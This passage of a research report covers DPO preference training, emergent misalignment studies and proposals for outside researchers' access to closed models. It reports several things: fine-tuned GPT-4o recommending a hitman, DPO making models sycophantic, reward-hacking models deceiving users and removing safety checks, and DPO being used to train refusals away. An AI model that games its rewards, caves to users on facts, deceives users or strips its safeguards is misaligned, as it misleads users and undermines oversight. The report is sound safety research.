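In the second case, the chosen answer has become about 20 times more likely and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely. DPO also weights each pair by 1 − σ(m), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less effect. When the group tried raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model responded to some Reddit posts by repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

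Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's shortcut does not, in principle, restrict the reward functions it can represent. For any reward function, some language model can represent it, apart from differences that change neither people's predicted choices nor which model is best. The proof does not guarantee that DPO and RLHF will produce the same model from a limited set of comparisons. Both methods also share the limits of Bradley and Terry's formula, which cannot describe people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

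### Tests on small models

The group's first test used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to complete movie reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier provided the true reward, so the group could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given amount of drift from the starting model. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of drift, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

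The second test was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare each summary with one a person had written. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best setting for randomness. PPO's results fell much more sharply than DPO's when the output was made more random. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26%.

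Using GPT-4 as the judge is a weak point, and the group compared its judgments with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when they did not, which would have favored PPO. The group used the first wording for its main results because it came closer to human opinion.

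The third test, on dialogue, used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the ones people had chosen in the original data. It did at least as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The test did not include a comparison with PPO because the group could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat untuned Pythia. Overall, the tests supported using DPO on small models but did not show whether it would work on large ones.

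Three junior researchers did most of the work under three senior ones, with grants from Stanford and the US Office of Naval Research. A Stanford center supplied part of the computing. Much of what they needed came from elsewhere:

- OpenAI had released GPT-2, and the nonprofit group EleutherAI had released GPT-J and Pythia;
- OpenAI had published people's comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic had published 170,000 dialogues with a preferred answer marked in each;
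- CarperAI, an open-source group, had already fine-tuned GPT-J to write summaries and released software for running PPO;
- OpenAI sold access to GPT-4.

Collecting that many comparisons would have cost far more than the training runs. The group mainly contributed the algebra and the experiments that tested it.

### From Stanford to Meta

Lambert, who has worked on several open models that use DPO, says people took until about the fall of 2023 to find data and settings that made it work well. One of the first successes was *Zephyr* (2023), a chat model with 7 billion weights. Its developers trained an open model from the French company Mistral on preferences that another AI model had supplied. Zephyr beat Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

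Meta then adopted the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less computing than PPO on large models and performed better, which partly settled the question of scale. OpenAI now offers DPO to customers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), for example, researchers used the company's service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs. Outsiders cannot tell how much DPO contributed to the leading companies' own best models.

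Since 2024, much of the field's effort has moved from preferences to tasks with checkable results, as *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes. The model attempts a math problem or programming task, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This again requires the infrastructure that DPO made unnecessary. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that the developer needs a separate system to generate and check answers, and must keep sending it the latest weights.

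DPO survives as one stage of training among several. *Olmo 3* (2025) used it just before training on checkable tasks, and *Limite 1B* (2026) also put a short DPO run before reinforcement learning. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning first and DPO second, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). *OffSeeker* (2026) used 21,000 preference pairs to train a research agent without the cost of reinforcement learning. Lambert considers DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", because most large labs have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Preferences remain useful where no program can check the answer, as with tone or tact, but *Olmo 3* has already extended automatic checking beyond math to more general tasks.

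### Flaws found later

The last row of the worked example shows a problem that appears in real training runs. The loss falls just as far when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability drops faster. In that row, the chosen answer becomes about 150 times less likely, and the probability it lost goes to other answers that nobody compared. Meta added a term to the loss to counter this.

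DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, so training can correct mistakes the model has only recently begun to make. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fixed comparisons can hide such failures. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a newer form of reinforcement learning because earlier work had found it substantially better than both DPO and PPO on similar data.

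Researchers at Stanford and Columbia found a flaw that is more worrying for safety, which is that DPO can make a model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) tested models on 1,000 factual questions that they had answered correctly, with a simulated user insisting that each answer was wrong. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% afterward.

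This behavior was hard to predict from the training data. A user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. But in about half the pairs, a large model had written the chosen answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user, and Olmo learned to do the same from answers on other topics. When the researchers trained on those pairs alone, the rate of giving in was 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels.

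Six related methods raised the rate at least as much, so the effect is not specific to DPO. DPO also does not always raise the rate, which fell slightly during the DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, whose developers drew answers from a mix of models. Blank and colleagues could trace the cause because Olmo's developers had released the training data and a copy of the model from each training stage.

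### More useful or safer?

A method for making models do what people prefer also makes them better products. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could object that DPO helped developers sell models at least as much as it made those models safe. The original paper partly supports this objection. Its tests measured how well models produced positive reviews, good summaries and helpful answers. The Anthropic dialogues it used also cover harmlessness, but GPT-4 was told to judge only which response was more helpful.

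*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar commercial example. The information company Thomson Reuters worked with Imperial College London to adapt an open-weight Chinese model for legal and tax work. The team used DPO as a cheaper way to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and the final training run cost less than $450,000. The average benchmark score rose from 73.0 to 78.5. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3, but resistance to adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 93.4 and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3. DPO was one of several training stages, so these figures don't measure its separate effect.

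The strongest reply is that DPO probably did little to speed up the leading companies, which already had RLHF, the staff to run it and strong commercial reasons to keep improving it. It made more difference to groups that could not get PPO to work, including safety researchers. Blank and colleagues, for example, trained more than a dozen models on different data to find out how preference training makes models sycophantic. A university would have found this much harder with PPO.

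That reply is less convincing when the concern is misuse. The loss favors whichever answer is labeled "chosen", so anyone with an open-weight model can label refusals as rejected and train the safeguards away. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this too, but DPO's low cost also helps people who want to misuse models. On balance, the objection seems weak as a complaint about the race between leading companies but stronger as a warning about open-weight models.

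### When a small team can matter

A few weeks after the group presented DPO at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Andrew Ng praised it in a letter titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. Ng took it as evidence that universities can still do leading research on language models, because mathematical insight does not require many chips. DPO itself needs little computing power. *WildTrace* (2026) ran the DPO stage for a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on eight chips, about the most that a typical academic with any chips had in 2024.

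*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives broader evidence of how often this happens than one famous success can. It examines 36 technical advances that went into the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, ran on a single Google machine with eight older chips. Universities can compete when experiments need little compute, but this gives them no advantage over company researchers who can run the same experiments.

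Barnett's figures probably understate the computing needed to develop an advance, because they leave out failed attempts and many of the later checks that an idea holds in larger models. They also exclude methods applied after pretraining, such as DPO. Among advances that needed significant computing, the amount used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical advance in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, more than the 600 that the University of Texas ordered in 2024.

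The Stanford group could solve its problem on paper and test the solution on small models. The solution was easy to adopt because developers could replace part of an existing training program and compare the results. Training on checkable tasks gives university groups fewer opportunities like this, because much of the difficulty lies in running large systems efficiently. The best-known simplification for this kind of training, an algorithm called GRPO that omits PPO's reward-predicting network, came from the company DeepSeek.

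The group also relied on companies' openness. OpenAI had published its training procedure, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released the human judgements that the experiments used. If they had kept these secret, as companies now do with much of their training, the Stanford researchers would have had no procedure to simplify and would have had to pay for the judgements themselves.

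## Emergent misalignment: a finding made through a company's fine-tuning service

In early 2025 a small group of researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user complained about a husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman. The group called this emergent misalignment. They trained the model through a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and none of them worked for OpenAI or had GPT-4o's weights.

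### The experiment

The group released the finding in February 2025, and eleven months later Nature published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Owain Evans, who supervised the project, and Jan Betley work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Evans is also at the University of California, Berkeley. Niels Warncke is at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, Anna Sztyber-Betley at Warsaw University of Technology, Daniel Tan at University College London, Xuchan Bao at the University of Toronto, Megha Srivastava at Stanford and Martín Soto at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nathan Labenz has no affiliation. Betley and Sztyber-Betley made the initial finding, so it came from both a nonprofit and a university.

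The training data was 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply whose code had an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

The group then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and separately for coherence. The group discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. By this measure, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original 0%. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and below 8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,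 an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code was not enough.
- Models trained to accept harmful requests did accept them, but they did not volunteer harm on other subjects.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, in conversations where the user had asked for it (to teach a class, say), also stayed largely normal.

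The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the replies. Slipping flaws into a stranger's software suggests malice in a way that writing them for a security class does not.

Misalignment also emerged from training data that contained no code. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences from a model that had been instructed to be evil, and left those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers mainly when questions imitated the format of the training data.

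The group had picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because they brought out interesting behavior. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rate was 6% on 48 questions the group had registered in advance. That is still far from zero, but it is a better guide to how often such a model would misbehave.

### What the service allowed

Customers uploaded a file of examples, and OpenAI trained a copy of the model on its own machines and let them query it. This gave outsiders more than black-box access, because they could change the model, but less than white-box access, because they could not see what had changed inside it or examine copies from partway through training. The group used Alibaba's open model to follow the effect step by step.

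A university could easily have run the GPT-4o experiment, which took a data file and some training fees, and several of the people who ran it were at universities. OpenAI supplied computing credits through a program for outside researchers. Its own staff could have run the same test with better tools, so the outsiders' contribution was deciding to try it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the discovery as an accident. This fits the prediction that people who choose their own work will produce more unexpected findings, though here a nonprofit provided that freedom as much as any university did.

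### Smaller models with the same flaw

Four months later, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

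Very little training was needed. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, but a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest kind, a table of weights W becomes

W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are single columns of numbers. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the developer trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Turner's group could produce broad misalignment by adding one such adapter to one table in the whole model.

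This work needed only open weights and hardware that many departments own. It also gave other academics a misaligned model whose internals they could study. Soligo, Turner and others recorded a model's internal activity during misaligned answers, averaged it, and subtracted the average for aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to a normal model's activity made it give misaligned answers, and removing the direction from several misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

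### OpenAI's search inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, all at OpenAI, wanted to know what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at some point in the model, then

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one recognizable thing, and each a measures how strongly that thing is present. Nearly all the a's are zero at any moment. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features.

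The team compared the average strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 that rose most. It then added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity to test whether the model would misbehave, and subtracted it from the activity of misaligned models to test whether they would improve. Ten features had strong effects. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

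The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A character who would give bad car-repair advice would probably also recommend robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on the bad advice strengthens that character, because imitating it makes the training answers more likely, and the model picks up the character's other behavior too. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that fine-tuning also weakens features tied to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring one of these features brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

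Two results had practical uses. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the team's misalignment test. A developer might therefore be able to use the feature to catch the problem before it shows up on such a test. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code was also enough to return it almost to normal.

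No university could have done this on GPT-4o, because the team needed the model's weights and internal activity, part of its original training data and a version without safety training. The team also ran reinforcement learning on another closed model, o3-mini, and showed that rewarding bad answers causes emergent misalignment even when the model has no written examples to copy. A university can apply the same methods to an open model, but cannot tell from the results what happened in GPT-4o.

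### Anthropic's training environments

Both groups had deliberately trained models on bad answers. Late in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how something similar could arise by accident. A model trained on programming tasks may learn to pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, a form of cheating called reward hacking. The researchers told a model about possible cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training, then trained it in environments the company used for its real products. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming.

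OpenAI had found a weaker version of this. Its reward-hacking models scored 0% on Wang's main misalignment test but were more likely to deceive users about tools the models did not have and to remove safety checks.

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment because they had neither Claude's weights nor the training environments. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) built the closest equivalent they could for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and public programming problems that they had made easy to cheat on.

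All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats, but they only sometimes became misaligned. In the worst runs without invented documents, the overall misalignment score was between 4% and 6.4%. Olmo models that learned about the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents scored between 5.7% and 12.8%, and much of this came from one test about framing a colleague, on which one model misbehaved 65% of the time. The GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents alone. In the larger model of each family, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

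It is unclear why the results differ. Anthropic's result may depend on something about Claude or about realistic training environments, or the institute's training may have been too short or too narrow. A well-equipped university could have run the institute's version, but only Anthropic can say which details of its own training matter. This is awkward for a regulator, because the company with the strongest evidence that ordinary training can go wrong is also the only one able to check that evidence.

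### When a finding carries over to a frontier model

Some of the evidence is encouraging for academics who work on small models, because a researcher who first saw the effect in a small open model would have been right to look for it in GPT-4o. The same basic effect has appeared in models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Meta, after several kinds of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training text had presented AI in different ways, and all four became misaligned when trained on each of three harmful datasets.

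Researchers might not have discovered emergent misalignment in open models first. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs.

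Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open models at ETH Zürich, the largest with 70 billion parameters (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). After training on insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions 0% of the time on average. If Betley's group had started with models like these, it would probably have found nothing and moved on. Even the result for Alibaba's model might have been dismissed as noise if GPT-4o had not already shown a much larger effect.

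A negative result in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. The choice of training data can hide this problem. Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models, which makes it a convenient way to produce misaligned models for study. But medical advice is much closer to questions about harm than code is, so some of the resulting misalignment is unsurprising, and the small models may not have the same fault as GPT-4o.

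Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago offer evidence for this worry. They measured how far each test question was from the training data inside the model before any fine-tuning, using

distance = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where h is the model's internal activity on the question, μ is its average activity on the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the later answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect match. They report the best layer of each model, which flatters the figure somewhat, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

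Li and colleagues also computed Soligo's misalignment direction for models trained on different data. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. They take this as evidence against a single cause of emergent misalignment. They also reject OpenAI's persona explanation, because a model that is only told to play an evil character does not follow the distance pattern.

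I don't think this refutes OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. OpenAI found that its toxic persona feature was active after training on either insecure code or bad advice, and could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting the feature. The Chicago models have 14 to 32 billion weights, and larger models may well represent character in a more unified way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) still defends a persona explanation, while accepting that the effect is much less universal than it first seemed. Li's group cannot run its test on GPT-4o, so the disagreement may last longer than it should.

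Size alone does not predict which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code, driven mainly by models above 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but they had no models that large. They scored each model by how much of the remaining room for bad behavior the training had used up:

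score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a behavior rises from 20% of answers to 60%, for example, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over eight behaviors and 13 datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3, a French model with 14 billion weights, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores. Newer models may be more robust, but Qwen3.8 also has an unusual design, and the adapter that Domingues and colleagues trained could not change some of the parts that pass information between words. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, because more runs would have required much more computing.

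Proposed remedies have transferred between models even less reliably. Betley and colleagues concluded from their results on Alibaba's model that stopping the training early would not separate the coding skill from the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually did. In five of the seven runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. They could not try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not offer copies of the model from partway through training. Instead, they made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

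OpenAI's quick fix with good examples is also worth re-examining. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples reversed misalignment almost immediately, then traced most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that other fixes lower the rate of bad answers, but some reappear when a prompt contains the right trigger.

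Small and open models have therefore been good for showing that an effect is possible and working out how to measure it, but poor for estimating how often it occurs in a frontier model or whether a remedy will work there. Company researchers can check the frontier model directly. University researchers did much of the skeptical work of 2026, including the larger tests that showed how much the original figures depended on the choice of model, data and questions. None of these studies fine-tuned a closed frontier model of that year, so they do not show how vulnerable current ones are.

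### The end of the service

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that made the discovery possible. According to its schedule, on May 7, 2026 it stopped allowing fine-tuning by organizations that had never done it before, and on July 2 by those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including all versions that customers have fine-tuned.

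After that, outsiders will be unable to repeat the experiment on the original models unless OpenAI makes a special arrangement. Researchers using the engineered mice never had this problem. Emergent misalignment is part of a fair argument for restricting such a service. Betley and colleagues warn that a company screening uploaded data for abuse may miss an attack, since the data need not contain most of the harmful behavior that results.

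Researchers who want to study the insecure-code effect without a company's help now need a very large open model. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect strongest in one with 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, storing the weights takes more memory than eight H100 chips have, so most academic groups could not run the model on their own chips.

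## Structured access: proposals for letting researchers study closed models

OpenAI ran its fine-tuning service for customers, but safety researchers also found it useful. Since 2022, several groups have proposed that companies build access specifically for research. Under structured access, a company lets researchers use a closed model in the ways their study requires, without handing over the model itself.

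### Lending a model without handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy it, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer can never take it back. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can still let people use the tool, while monitoring what they do with it and withdrawing any capability that proves dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early language model, by giving approved customers access only through its website or an API.

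Releasing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot.

Companies restrict access to prevent misuse, theft and the loss of commercial secrets, and a single leak can cause all three. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, describes a leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave approved outside researchers the model in February 2023, and all of it, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Keeping the weights in-house does not remove the risk entirely,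 because a rival can train a cheaper model on the original model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

Shevlane thought academics could still have access despite these risks. A researcher could write a program that analyzes a model's internal activity, and the company could run it and send back the results. Or the company could give approved researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane raises the objection that this leaves a great deal of power with the developer. The company would choose who studies its models unless governments required a minimum of outside access or an independent body set the terms.

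### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out what access safety research actually requires. They sorted it into five kinds:

- sampling, which means sending prompts automatically, seeing the probability of each possible next word and choosing how the model picks among them;
- fine-tuning, whether on examples, by reinforcement learning or toward a goal the researcher defines;
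- inspecting the weights and the activity inside the model;
- modifying that activity while the model runs, for instance by switching off one component to see what it does;
- background material, such as the training data, copies saved during training, and related models that differ only in size or in how much fine-tuning they had.

Sampling access tells researchers more if it includes the probabilities of possible answers. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. A researcher who sends the prompt 1,000 times and sees only the answers has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1,000). With access to the probabilities, a single prompt shows the answer's 0.1% probability.

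Bucknall and Trager examined 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. The table shows how the papers' researchers accessed the models they studied.

| Model studied | Alignment papers | Evaluation papers | Interpretability papers | Robustness papers (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by own organization | 11 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Open model | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
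| Reached through an API | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture of these | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models, five used an API and one used a model built at its authors' own institution. The sample leans toward industry because the search began with papers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two smaller safety groups, then added papers that cited them. It also leaves out studies that researchers abandoned.

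In interviews with 12 researchers, seven, all mainly academics, said that access often decided whether a project happened at all. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about the models behind their APIs. One writer had attributed a model's odd behavior to its training on human preferences, then learned that the model had received no such training. Some abilities also appeared only in the largest models. The best open models struggled to keep track of letters standing in for words, so there was little point in searching them for the mechanism behind that ability. That complaint is weaker now that open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

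The access researchers needed differed a great deal by field. Evaluators could do much of their work by sampling model outputs, although collecting enough samples for reliable statistics could strain an academic budget. Alignment researchers needed several kinds of fine-tuning and families of related models. Robustness researchers also needed probabilities and gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the result. One interviewee said that for interpretability research, "you'd need everything".

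Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build a research API with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

- reliable facts about which model is answering and how the company trained it;
- the probabilities behind each answer, and a choice of sampling methods;
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out;
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of the algorithm;
- families of related models.

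Researchers who are more trusted would get the more sensitive features, and a board independent of the company's own research could judge applications. The third feature would have kept GPT-4o available to anyone who wanted to repeat the insecure-code experiment.

The 2023 proposal for a research API left out access to internal activity and weights, on the grounds that these were too sensitive to share when the methods for studying them were so immature. This was reasonable at the time, but it has become outdated faster than the rest of the proposal. An academic who wanted to look in another closed model for an early warning like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature would need the access to internals that the API omits.

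### Why prompts may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. Its main point is that black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but give only weak evidence that it doesn't, because nobody can try every input.

Their example is a model that may pander to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare the answers it gives conservatives and liberals. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can, the model probably has nothing to base its pandering on. The classifiers might be too weak, but this is still better evidence than a few hundred ordinary-looking answers.

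Black-box testing has other weaknesses. An outsider who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. Asking the model why it refused doesn't settle this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only hidden. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then tried them on the closed ones.

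Google took the opposite view when it lobbied over the EU's AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing more carefully, as the necessary minimum. It argues that such testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Both papers would have auditors prompt the model, but they disagree about when auditors need more access than that.

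The companies' better argument is that deeper access could expose the model to theft. Researchers have used the probabilities from an API to recover details of a commercial model's internal structure, and an outsider with full access to a model's internal activity may be able to work out its weights approximately. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests without being able to copy the model, either through a special API or at the company's offices. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and to financial auditors, whose contracts and the law require them to protect clients' secrets. A company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

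These comparisons show that the problem is manageable, but Casper and colleagues concede that designing an API that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. Outsiders also have difficulty telling a company's security reasons from its commercial ones. OpenAI cited both when it withheld GPT-4's size and training method.

### Three levels of access and a table of risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a definition with three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

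| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, copies from different points in training, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | A minor update |
| AL2 | Probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | Details of the company's test methods and tool settings | At least 20 working days | A large jump in ability |
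| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning toward a custom goal, the filters themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | A release that depends on the test results |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it gives far more than an ordinary account. They consider it the minimum under the code and think companies could provide AL2 today. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters work, which is roughly AL2. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

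The RUSI report, published in May 2026 with Google's support, uses the same levels to ask what could go wrong. A taskforce of evaluators, company staff and security specialists helped to build a matrix that sets eight kinds of access against eight risks. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

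| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |

When an evaluator asks to read a model's internals, the matrix lists theft as a risk to the company. A companion list includes suggested controls, such as secure hardware, an environment that no file can leave, and a log of every session. The evaluator's credentials should expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast the project.

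The ratings are expert judgments that Hurel and colleagues present as provisional, and they could mislead a company that read them too quickly. Prompts rate "high" for bypassing safeguards, but customers can send prompts once a product is on sale, so refusing a researcher the same access would prevent very little. "Reading internals" covers both copying the weights, which is theft of the whole model, and studying the activity they produce, which may need only a small sample from one layer.

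### One university project at each level

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a closed model ever gives an answer that it internally represents as false. The group collects several thousand simple statements, half of them true, and records the model's internal activity h as it reads each one. It then fits a probe, a small classifier that estimates

probability that the model represents the statement as true = σ(w·h + b),

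where σ turns any number into a probability, as it did in the formula for preferences. The group adjusts the numbers w and b until the probe separates true statements from false ones, then checks it on new topics. Finally, it tells the model to sell a product with a known defect, asks about the defect, and applies the probe to the model's own answers.

| Access | What the group can do | What a positive result would show |
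|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Ask about the defect with and without the sales instructions | The product contradicts itself |
| AL1 | Turn off the filters, read the written reasoning, compare copies from training | The model, not a filter, produces the false answer, and the habit began at a certain stage |
| AL2 | Measure the probability of the true answer, and fine-tune for honesty on other topics | The true answer was within easy reach |
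| AL3 | Run the probe, then alter the activity it reads | Internal activity marks the answer as false, and altering it changes the answer |

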